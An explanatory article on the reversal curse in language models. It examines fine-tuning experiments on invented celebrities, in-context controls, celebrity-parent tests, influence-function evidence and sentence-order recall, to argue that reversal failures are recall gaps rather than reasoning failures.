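# The reversal curse and other recall gaps that look like reasoning failures

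## Stored facts, inference and chains of thought

The reversal curse is the failure of large language models to recall a fact in the opposite direction from how they learned it. A model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B, although it makes the same reversal easily when the sentence is in its prompt. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the failure its name. Models can also recite some facts that they cannot give in answer to a question, and recall some facts in one language or format but not in another. All of these failures look like poor reasoning from the outside, but they may not be, and the difference matters to anyone trying to find out why a model got something wrong.

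*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. If a model answers the Stone Roses, it may have lacked the premise: nothing available to it as it answered connected the Boardwalk with Oasis, so it named another well-known Manchester band. Or it may have had the premise and reasoned badly from it. For example, the prompt might have included a history of the club that mentions both bands and states that Oasis debuted there, and the model still drew the wrong conclusion. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A missing premise calls for different training text or a search tool that puts the fact in the prompt, and neither will help a model that had the fact and mishandled it.

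### How a fact gets into a model

The models that show the reversal curse are autoregressive, meaning they are trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines the procedure. The model receives the opening of a passage, say "Oasis played their first gig at the", and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that does follow, "Boardwalk", and very slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the same opening would give "Boardwalk" a higher probability next time. After training on enough text, the model writes fluent prose and completes many sentences with the right fact.

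For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

known as the loss, which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came. Each $x_t$ in the sum is a prediction target, a token that the loss requires the model to predict. The prediction runs one way only. When "Boardwalk" is the prediction target, "Oasis" is among the tokens before it; when "Oasis" was the prediction target, the Boardwalk had not come up yet.

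The model writes by making the same kind of prediction repeatedly. Each time, a program picks a token with a high probability, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The first phase of training is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is a shorter round of training on chosen material. Fine-tuning can make a model more conversational, and researchers also use it to teach a model new facts under controlled conditions.

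When a training sentence links two entities, the source is the entity it names first and the target is the entity it names second. (A prediction target, by contrast, is a single token.) A forward question, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", has the target as its answer, and a reverse question, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", has the source as its answer.

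A model's parametric knowledge is what its weights hold after training, when they stay fixed. Text in the prompt is in context, meaning the model reads it as it answers. This text doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts without it. The difference is roughly that between a closed-book exam and an open-book one. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) makes the same distinction between weights and context.

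In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that training on a sentence mostly teaches a model the sentence's explicit content, whereas a model with the sentence in context can also use its latent content. For example, "Plato taught Aristotle" explicitly answers "Who did Plato teach?", but the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" is latent, something a reader could work out.

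A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Some models produce one when the prompt asks for it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before they answer. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including the trace so far, so a trace can bring a fact from the weights into the context. Once the model has written "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", that sentence is as available to it as if the user had typed it.

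In a trace, the model both recalls facts and draws conclusions from them, often in the same sentence. One way it recalls a fact is by first writing down related facts, which make the wanted one easier to produce. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. The facts it writes down may be false, so the model can reason correctly from an invented premise, as in "The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, so the answer is the Stone Roses."

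### Encoding, recall, recognition and belief

A model encodes a fact when it holds that fact in its weights, and it shows this by reproducing the fact in a context like the one it learned it in. Suppose its training text included an encyclopaedia article saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The tester supplies the article up to the words "their first gig at the" and sees whether the model continues with "Boardwalk". Calderon and colleagues, who test encoding this way, switch off chain of thought because a model that can reason at length might work the answer out from other facts or make an educated guess. Its success would then not be evidence that it had stored the fact.

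Recall is producing an encoded fact in answer to a question that does not contain it. It can succeed for one question and fail for another. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but fail to name the band when asked who first played there. Recognition is easier because the model only has to pick Oasis from a list of four bands. A blind guess would be right one time in four, so a single correct choice proves little. People experience a similar difference when they can't recall a name but recognize it as soon as somebody says it. Calderon and colleagues also draw this comparison, without claiming that models work as human memory does.

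A stored belief is a fact that the weights both encode and make available when the model needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a common view on which a person believes something if they have a representation of it in memory that is apt to be called up for relevant inferences. By the same standard, a model that completes the Oasis article correctly and cannot name the band that started out at the Boardwalk has encoded the fact but, for the purposes of that question, does not believe it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly notes that some of the beliefs people are not currently thinking about are easier to reach than others, and that different prompts trigger recall differently.

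"Belief" here is a functional term that describes what the stored fact does and doesn't imply a mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026) use the term in the same way in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a single hidden quantity, estimate it from some of a model's answers and test how well it predicts the others, without settling the philosophical dispute.

Herrmann and Levinstein have a stricter standard for belief. They look for an internal representation that is accurate and coherent, works the same way across subjects, and plays a part in what the model writes. Coherence includes treating "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as the same belief. A model that can recall the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis, but not Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk, doesn't meet this standard. Anyone who adopts it should say that such a model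 has something less than a belief about the gig, whereas the looser usage still calls it a belief but ties it to the question asked.

A model fails at inference when it draws a wrong conclusion from available premises or misses a valid one. If the prompt states that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk and that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, and the model answers that they first played in Liverpool, it has failed at inference. If neither sentence is in the prompt and the model cannot recall where the club was, the same answer is a recall failure rather than an inference failure.

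### Three kinds of reversal

"Reversing" a statement can mean swapping the two sides of an identity, replacing a relation with its inverse, or changing "if A then B" into "if B then A". Only the first two are logically valid, and the reversal curse does not involve conditionals.

Identity is symmetric. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, an invented fact from Berglund and colleagues, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, because the name and the description pick out the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* notes that symmetry follows from two more basic principles, that everything is identical to itself and that if $x = y$ then whatever holds of $x$ holds of $y$ (Leibniz's Law). If $x = y$, then since $x$ is identical to $x$, Leibniz's Law implies that $y$ is also identical to $x$. This applies only when "is"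 expresses identity. "Oasis is a band" puts Oasis in a class, so nobody should expect to recover Oasis from "a band is".

Many facts relate two different things, so reversing them means changing the wording as well as the order. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, Tom Cruise is her son. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) bases its general definition on this case: for a relation $R$ between $a$ and $b$, the model handles $aRb$ but has trouble with $bR^{-1}a$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. "On" and "under" are such a pair, as are "more dangerous than" and "less dangerous than". The inference is as valid as it is for identity, but the reverse question may have several right answers, which grading has to allow for. A person has one biological mother and may have many children, and any number of bands may have started out at the same club, which is presumably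 why the Boardwalk question asks for a famous one.

If a band played its first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester, then it has played in Manchester. The converse, that any band that has played in Manchester made its debut at the Boardwalk, is false. Statements about classes behave the same way, though the same sentence can also have a valid reversal. "All dogs are mammals" implies that mammals include dogs, but not that all mammals are dogs. A model that declines to infer the invalid converse is right, and a test that marks it down for this does not measure the reversal curse.

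It is easy to mistake a statement's converse for something that follows from it. In a list of further relations to study, Berglund and colleagues pair "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y". The second statement is equivalent to the converse, "Y implies X", and does not follow from the first. The statement that does follow is the contrapositive, "not Y implies not X".

### The claim and what would count against it

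The gaps may lie in what a model has stored or can retrieve rather than in its logic. If so, a model that misses the Boardwalk question should answer correctly once the sentence about Oasis is in its context, whether that sentence comes from the prompt or from the model's own chain of thought.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) instead classifies the reversal curse as a failure of logic, in which models do not infer a trivial equivalence. Its definition of a reasoning failure is broad enough to include factual incorrectness, so a missing fact can count as bad reasoning by definition. Schemes for labelling errors in written reasoning also differ. *ReasoningLens* (2026) has a "knowledge error" category that covers incorrect recall. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, also has a category for misused knowledge, but it counts missing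 premises as reasoning errors, along with fallacies and invalid steps.

Much of this is a dispute about labels, but part of it is substantive. Berglund and colleagues observe that, from one angle, the curse is a failure of deduction in the training process, because the model was trained on "A is B" but did not learn "B is A", which follows from it. That seems right as far as it goes, but training would have had to make the deduction before any question was asked, and people skip most deductions of that sort too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets. Nobody supposes that this person has separately stored that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. The person can quickly derive each of these when it comes up, because the number eight comes to mind. The model would similarly have to recall the sentence about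 Oasis, and a question about the Boardwalk may not prompt it to do so. Whether one calls that a lapse of logic in training or a gap in storage, it is different from an inference failure, in which the model mishandles premises while answering.

The clearest evidence against the claim that reversal failures are recall gaps would be a model that fails the reversal with the original sentence in its prompt, since nothing is then missing. Traces in which the model writes "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and then names another band would be nearly as strong. The claim would also be hard to defend if training on the fact in both orders did nothing for the reverse question. The fairest comparison keeps the facts constant and changes only whether they are in the model's weights or its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen,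 Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses this design.

A wrong answer to a bare question is weak evidence about whether recall or reasoning failed. Berglund and colleagues point out that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A", because models are trained to predict what people would write, and a model might deduce it without outputting it. Nobody can watch retrieval happen either, so defenders of the recall explanation could blame retrieval for any failure on a fact in the weights, but they should not. The strongest evidence therefore comes from cases in which the premise was plainly available, because the experimenter put it in the prompt or the model wrote it in its trace. When a premise turns out to be missing, tests of encoding and recognition help show whether the weights lack the fact or the question failed to elicit it.

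## The fine-tuning experiments on invented celebrities

Testing whether a model can reverse a fact requires knowing the order in which the model learned it. This is nearly impossible for a real band such as Oasis, because the training text may put the band first in one article and the club first in another. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing celebrities. They fine-tuned models on sentences that each stated a fact about these people in a fixed order, then asked about the facts in both orders.

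### Experiment 1

GPT-4 wrote pairs of made-up names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The researchers intended each description to fit only one person, which makes the reversal valid.

Berglund and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into three sets of 30. The first set always gave the name before the description, the second always gave the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. They didn't test the models on the third set, but included it to help them by showing that facts of this kind can be stated in either order.

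Each fact came in 30 wordings (60 for the third set, 30 in each order), for a total of 3,600 short documents. The paraphrases were sometimes florid but always kept the order of the original sentence.

The main subject was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave it ten new prompts for each fact. Some were questions and others were unfinished sentences, such as "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is called". An answer counted only if it matched the right one exactly. The model always wrote its most probable token, so luck played no part in the output. The largest model scored as follows:

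| Order in training | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The forward scores show that fine-tuning stored facts in the weights. The 50% is low partly because a description of several words is harder to match exactly than a name. The model may not have learned some of the name-first facts, and it can't reverse what it never learned, but that would account for at most half of the reverse failures.

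The reverse scores are lower than guessing would produce. A model that answered each question about the first set with a random one of its 30 names would be right 3.3% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Their fine-tuned model always favoured names that had been answers in training, whatever description it was completing. Asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, such a model names somebody else from its training data. This makes the zero harder to interpret, because a strong tendency to produce certain names could hide a weak memory of the right one.

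### The likelihood test

Berglund and colleagues had a second measure that can pick up a weak memory. Instead of looking at what the model wrote, they looked at the probability that it gave to the right name. For a description $d$ with the correct name $n$ and a random wrong name $n'$, they compared

$$\log P(n \mid d) \quad \text{and} \quad \log P(n' \mid d),$$

averaging each over the ten prompts for that fact. If training on name-first sentences about Barrington had left even a faint link from the film to the director, the first quantity should tend to be higher, even where some third name came out on top.

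They fine-tuned each size of GPT-3 three times, and the correct name beat the random one in only one of the 12 runs. These are the three runs of the largest model, along with the run that came nearest to a statistically significant difference:

| Model size | Correct name | Random name | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | −10.47 | −10.28 | 0.81 |
| 175 billion | −19.49 | −18.79 | 0.66 |
| 175 billion | −10.87 | −11.15 | 0.62 |
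| 6.7 billion | −10.20 | −9.26 | 0.07 |

If these are natural logarithms, −10.47 is a probability of about one in 35,000 and −10.28 is about one in 29,000. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Berglund and colleagues applied two statistical tests, and no run had a p-value below 0.05 on either. The 6.7-billion-parameter run that came closest gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

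With 30 facts per run, these tests could miss a slight effect. But after the same fine-tuning, the largest model correctly answered half of one set of forward questions and nearly all of the other, so any ability to answer reverse questions that the tests missed would be negligible by comparison.

### What failed to help

Negative results invite the suspicion that a better set-up would have worked, so the researchers tried quite a few. The 30 paraphrases and the third set of facts were already attempts to help, and neither did. Nor did any of these:

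- Using a larger model. GPT-3 did no better on reversals with 175 billion weights than with 350 million.
- Changing the training settings. The researchers tried 20 combinations of batch size and learning rate on the smallest GPT-3, and 12 on a 7-billion-weight model from Llama-1, Meta's first Llama family.
- Adding data. They raised the numbers to 100 facts per set and 100 wordings per fact, or 40,000 documents. The smallest GPT-3 then answered 99.9% of the forward questions about description-first facts and none of the reverse ones.
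- Replacing the statements with pairs of questions and answers, and training for up to 20 passes through the data.
- Prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short string of artificial input vectors that go in front of the prompt. Llama learned 30 wordings of the Barrington fact this way. When it then had to predict the ending of a reversed sentence, the right description helped it no more than an irrelevant one.

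A newer model behaves the same way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, on the celebrity data with ordinary next-token training. The model scored near 0% on the reversals, although half of the facts appeared in both orders.

A more serious worry is that these experiments all rely on fine-tuning, which is a brief and rather artificial way to teach a model facts. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they chose fine-tuning over pre-training because of the cost. But in *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on facts about invented entities and got the same near-zero result, so the curse is not limited to fine-tuning.

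### Reversed instructions

In Experiment 3, Berglund and colleagues replaced the celebrities with instructions for answering particular questions. One version of the training text put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-1 models of three sizes on one version or the other and then asked the questions.

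Models trained on the question-first version gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time. With the answer-first version, accuracy stayed below 7% and fluctuated throughout 20 passes through the data. Even those few correct answers may not mean that a model had learned an instruction, because the answers were related in meaning to their questions, so a model could get some right by choosing a trained answer that suited the topic.

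This result is hard to explain by a missing rule of logic. The two forms of instruction mean the same thing and differ only in word order, so the models had no inverse relation to work out, yet changing the order was enough to make them fail. In the celebrity experiment, by contrast, a model has to get from "A is B" to "B is A", so it could fail because it does not know that identity is symmetric.

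### The same facts in the prompt

The case for calling the failure a recall gap depends on a control experiment in an appendix to the paper. Berglund and colleagues stated each invented fact in GPT-3's prompt in one order and asked about it in the other. The prompt might state that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington and then ask what Daphne Barrington is known for. It also included three worked examples.

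With the facts in the prompt, the three larger models reversed all of them in both directions. The smallest model reversed all the name-first facts and 29 of the 30 description-first ones (96.67%). When the facts were only in its weights, the largest model had scored 0.0% and 0.1% in the two directions.

This test is easy, however. Apart from the worked examples, the prompt contains a single fact, so the model can succeed by copying the other half of the sentence. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, attributed the success in context to template matching. He called the reversal curse a failure in reasoning, and he thought a system that really grasped the relation could use it however the question was phrased.

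Lampinen and colleagues made the test harder by putting the training documents for a whole dataset into the prompt together (or a random eighth of them for the largest datasets). The model had to find the relevant sentence among many similar ones and could not simply copy the only name in the prompt. They then compared the probability it gave to the correct name with those it gave to three other celebrities. With the documents in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to 100% on the reversals. It scored near zero after fine-tuning on the documents, and near chance if it had never seen them, which confirms that it could not guess the facts.

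The researchers also tested knowledge augmentation, in which a model is given a sentence in its prompt and writes rephrasings and reversals of it, which are then added to the fine-tuning set. A model fine-tuned on the enlarged set did about as well on the reversals as one with the documents in its prompt. This result shows that a model can answer the reverse question from its weights once training has stated the fact in that order.

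### Where the control is weaker

Having the sentence in the prompt does not always help as much. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context fell considerably. They also tried 100 comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Putting the comparisons in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin than with the celebrities.

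The comparisons are arguably the better test of inference. Both options contain both names, so the model can't answer by copying a name and has to change "more" to "less". Some of its errors occur even though the premise is in the prompt, and such errors would count against the recall explanation.

How much these errors matter depends on why the model made them. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that models use a long prompt less effectively when it is full of unfamiliar words. The celebrity data support this, because swapping in nonsense names lowers the score without changing the logic of each fact. If they are right, the model has trouble finding the sentence that states a fact, even though it is in the prompt. The explanation is plausible but still a conjecture. Giving the model one nonsense comparison at a time would test it directly.

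A smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some other inferences, such as syllogisms, with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Small models often use their prompts poorly, so a failure in context may reflect the model's size as well as the problem.

Fine-tuned models do manage some reversals. Lampinen and colleagues built a dataset around 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for everything, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone brought accuracy on reversals above chance, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the answer. If the training text says that eagles have wings, a model can guess that eagles are a type of bird without recalling "birds include eagles". When Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Latent learning* by choosing wrong answers with similar associations to the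 right one, performance fell. A correct reverse answer may therefore be an educated guess rather than recall. The celebrity experiment is a cleaner test because its isolated facts give no such clues.

### The argument from the control

Set out in steps, the case for a recall gap goes like this:

1. After training, the model answers forward questions about a fact, so its weights encode the fact.
2. It cannot answer the reverse question when the fact is only in its weights.
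3. It can answer the reverse question when the sentence is in its prompt.
4. The inference from the sentence to the answer is the same in both cases.
5. A model that could not make this inference would fail in both cases.

The model therefore fails at step 2 because the fact is unavailable when it answers, not because it cannot draw the inference.

Step 3 has a gap as Berglund and colleagues tested it. Their control put the facts in GPT-3's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them, so it tested the same kind of model but not the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning might have damaged that copy's ability to reverse any fact at all.

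Lampinen and colleagues closed this gap in *Latent learning* by testing a single trained model in all the relevant conditions. They trained it on 20,000 relations among 1,000 invented entities, such as "X contains Y", along with the reversals of all but 200. The model could recall the forward relations from its weights, and it could reverse a relation in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the 200 reversals missing from its training. They also trained a version with a retrieval system that put the relevant training document into the prompt among some irrelevant ones, and it did very well on the same 200. Retrieving only irrelevant documents made little difference, so the benefit came from the relevant fact rather than the extra text.

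The same experiment shows that a model can fail the control. About one training document in eight stated a relation and its reversal together. When the researchers left these documents out, the version with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right, even though the fact was in its context. That is an inference failure, or close to one. Models seem to learn how to reverse a sentence in context from texts that say the same thing both ways, and a model that has not learned this fails even when it has the fact it needs. GPT-3 and Gemini had clearly learned to do this.

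Marcus's objection bears on step 5. A model that reverses a sentence in its prompt may only be matching patterns, with no grasp of the relation at all. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, concede that a model could solve some of their own in-context tests by shallow matching, because the tests mention so few people. But the argument requires only that the model get the right answer from the sentence in its prompt, whether or not it understands identity in any deep sense. If matching a template is enough to get from "Daphne Barrington is the director" to "the director is Daphne Barrington", it would also be enough if the model had first written the sentence out from memory. When asked the reverse question, the fine-tuned model lacks the sentence to match.

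The argument leaves open whether the weights contain a link from the film to Barrington that the question fails to activate, or no such link. The likelihood test favours the second possibility, since we might expect a dormant link to raise the probability of her name a little.

### Did training fail to make a deduction?

Berglund and colleagues changed how they described the result. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop version, they wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction" and do not generalize a common pattern in their training data. When the paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they had dropped the phrase about logical deduction from the abstract, kept the point about the pattern, and added that models can deduce the reverse if "A is B" is in context.

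The body of the paper still describes the result as a failed deduction in training, but calls this a simplification. So besides a recall gap, the result can be read as a failure to draw a conclusion during training or as a failure to learn a regularity.

The first reading explains why the information is missing. A database program that treated identity as symmetric would add "B is A" as soon as somebody entered "A is B", but ordinary training does not do this. Understood this way, the reading agrees with the recall explanation. The two conflict only if "failure of deduction" means that the model cannot make the deduction, and the control rules that out for single sentences like those about the celebrities.

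Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether logic is the obstacle. They trained small models from scratch on sentences about invented families, such as "A is the father of B", and then asked two kinds of question. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires an inference from "father" to "son", but the answer, B, still comes second, as it did in training. The training sentence directly states the answer to "Who is the father of B?", but that answer, A, comes first in the sentence. If deduction were the problem, the question about the son should be harder. Under suitable training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that required the inference but kept the order. When the order changed, accuracy fell far below that on the matching forward questions. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", which use the same word in both directions.

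The 95% may overstate how well the models understand kinship. With 2,000 invented families in the training data, they reached that score on people who appeared in training but scored near zero when the prompt introduced new people and asked for the same inference. They may have answered the question about the son simply by associating A's name with B's. Zhu and colleagues got good results with new people only after training on many more families. Still, the recall explanation would lead us to expect an association that works from A to B but not from B to A.

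On the second reading, the model has failed to learn a pattern in how people write. Somebody who writes "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" will often go on to write "the ninth Chancellor of Germany, Olaf Scholz". Berglund and colleagues note that if a training text contains $n = d$ for some name and description, then $d = n$ is more likely to appear than a mismatched pair $d' = n'$. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence whenever it trained on the original. The likelihood test measures almost directly whether this happens. Berglund and colleagues call the lack of any rise a failure of meta-learning, that is, of learning how to learn from text of this kind.

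The order of the training sentences does not excuse the models' failure. The test supplies the first half of the reversed sentence, "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is called", and checks which name comes next. Some name has to follow, and nothing in the training data makes a random celebrity as good a candidate as Barrington. A model that has seen 30 sentences about Barrington, all with her name first, does have some evidence that people do not put it the other way round, but that is only a good reason to give the reversed sentence as a whole a low probability.

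A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure either. A third of the facts in Experiment 1 appeared in both orders, as did half of those Coda-Forno and colleagues used. In *Latent learning*, the model saw 99% of its relations in both orders and still got almost none of the remaining reversals right. It had learned to reverse relations given in its prompt, but it did not do the same with the facts it learned in training.

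Whether it could do so seems to depend on how the model represents the people involved. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard autoregressive models on facts in which each entity was represented by a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw one group of entities in both directions, for six pairs of inverse relations, and another group in one direction only. They then reversed the one-way facts rather well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.975 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first and always ranking second would give 0.5. Training can therefore produce something that looks like deduction from stored facts, without any special data or method, when the facts come in a form that ordinary text does not have.

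The second reading therefore describes a real shortcoming, since a better learner would have handled the training differently. It is also compatible with the recall explanation, which is about what the model lacks when someone asks it a question. Marcus objects that nobody should have to supply the fact in the prompt. This seems fair as a complaint about how models learn, but it doesn't show that the model would reason badly if it had the fact.

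## Recall gaps about real people and books

Ordinary training text is less uniform than the sentences about the invented celebrities. If it states most facts in both orders, models will answer most reverse questions correctly and the curse will hardly matter in practice. Researchers have therefore tested ordinary pretrained models for the same gap, using facts about real families and the text of well-known books.

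### Celebrities and their parents

In Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

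The scoring was generous, since GPT-4 had ten tries at each question and needed only one correct answer. The extra tries were allowed because GPT-4 might name a sibling of the celebrity instead. The paper also gives a lower score of 28%, apparently the average for a single try.

The 79% and 33% figures are not directly comparable. The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, while the 33% is a share of the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. Some such filter is necessary, but it also creates a drop in accuracy. A model that got a random half of all questions right, whatever their direction, would score 100% on the forward questions used to select the pairs and 50% on the reverse ones, even with no reversal curse.

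Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models, which were not used to choose the pairs. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so the filter can't fully explain the gap. It may still have widened the gap a little, because GPT-4 probably succeeded more often with families whose parents are easy to find online, and the other models were trained on much of the same text.

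Llama-1 also helps with a second worry, that GPT-4 may have been declining to answer. OpenAI may have trained it to protect people's privacy, and it may have applied this too broadly. Song and colleagues reprint its reply about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, "I'm sorry, I don't have that information", which could be either a refusal or a failure to recall. The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" when it had no answer. The Llama-1 models were base models, not trained to act as assistants, and the researchers measured the probability they gave to the correct name, so a refusal could not hide the answer.

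Ambiguous names are harder to deal with. Most celebrities' parents are obscure, and some have very common names. One example in the Llama prompt gives Aaron Taylor-Johnson's mother as Sarah Johnson. A request to name a child of Sarah Johnson has many correct answers, so a model that doesn't name the actor has not necessarily failed to reverse the relation. Other features of the test make the reverse question easier. The answer is always someone famous, and a shared surname can reveal it, as with Karen Lawrence and her daughter Jennifer.

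The questions differ in wording as well as order, since one asks for a mother or father and the other for a child. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) tests the two differences separately. The experiment trained models on statements about children and parents, varying both the order of the names and the word for the relation, and then asked eight kinds of question. The models did far better when the names came in the same order as in training, and the relation word made little difference. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results with invented families.

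None of these checks shows what GPT-4's training text contained. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the text names the parent before the celebrity less often than the reverse. This is plausible, since few people write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer except as Tom Cruise's mother. But they could not inspect the text, and they call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. The 33% of questions that GPT-4 answered correctly may mostly be about parents whom the text does name first. If so, GPT-4 may not have reversed anything even in those cases.

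### Why Tom Cruise no longer works as a test

The example of Tom Cruise's mother became famous. The news site The Decoder covered it and reported that GPT-4 could connect mother and son once both names had come up in the same chat. This is an informal version of the control that puts the facts in the prompt. When asked why it had failed earlier, GPT-4 responded that its training data might not often mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer in connection with her son. That may be right, but it is a guess, because GPT-4 can't look through its training data.

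The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is now widely repeated online, usually with the answer. Song and colleagues' 2026 survey prints the fact in both directions. A model trained since 2023 was probably trained on the fact in the order that GPT-4 apparently lacked. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a teaching page on the reversal curse, tells students that newer models are likely to get the question right, and includes a hint to compare the study's date with a model's training cutoff. A current model's success on this example is therefore weak evidence that it can reverse facts.

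*How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* recommends using minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. The tester first confirms that the model can name a celebrity's parent, then opens a new conversation, so that the first answer isn't in context, and asks the model to name that parent's child. Anyone testing a current model should also switch off its web search, which could put the fact in context.

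### Tracing the effect to training text

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) had access to the training text, which was not available in Experiment 2. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they examined pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights and searched part of that text for the passages that had most affected a given answer.

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one more passage were in its training text. The obvious way to find out is to add the passage and train the model again, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of passages. The influence function approximates the result from the finished model. Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a passage $z$, and let $f$ be the log-probability that it gives to some completion. The influence of the passage on the completion is

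$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

Here $-\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which training on the passage would move the weights, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that would make the completion more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the weights change in each direction. The influence is high when training on the passage would also make the completion more likely, and near zero when it would make no difference.

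Grosse and colleagues applied this to the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", counting only the probability of the name. The most influential passages consistently contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", with the phrase first. This order held in the larger models even though the exact wording varied a good deal.

This alone could mean that people usually write the sentence in that order. The researchers wrote their own training passages about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much each passage would help a model complete the sentence with his name. Paraphrases had a high influence when the name came after the description, and a much lower but nonzero influence when it came first. When the researchers deleted the description from the name-first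 passage, its influence stayed the same. The passage had therefore taught the model nothing about who was president of Astrobia, and its remaining influence came from containing the words "Zorald Pfaff", which makes them more likely anywhere.

The same thing happened with translation from English to Mandarin. Nearly all the most influential passages had the English first, and swapping the order sharply reduced their influence. In one example, influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for a passage with only the Mandarin.

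These estimates cover only small changes around a model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes during training, which the method would miss. They also searched only a fraction of the training text. Still, they reached the same conclusion as Berglund and colleagues using a different method. That agreement makes the recall explanation of the celebrity results more believable, although it can't show which sentences GPT-4 was trained on.

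### The sentence before

Testing recall with books avoids several of the problems that arise with celebrities. Every edition of *Pride and Prejudice* prints its sentences in the same order, two neighbouring sentences are about equally common in the training text, and privacy rules don't prevent quoting Jane Austen. The forward question is which sentence comes next, and the reverse question is which one came before.

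Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in mid-2023 on 2,873 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel, excluding sentences shorter than 50 characters or longer than 300. Given one sentence, GPT-4 produced the next one correctly 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

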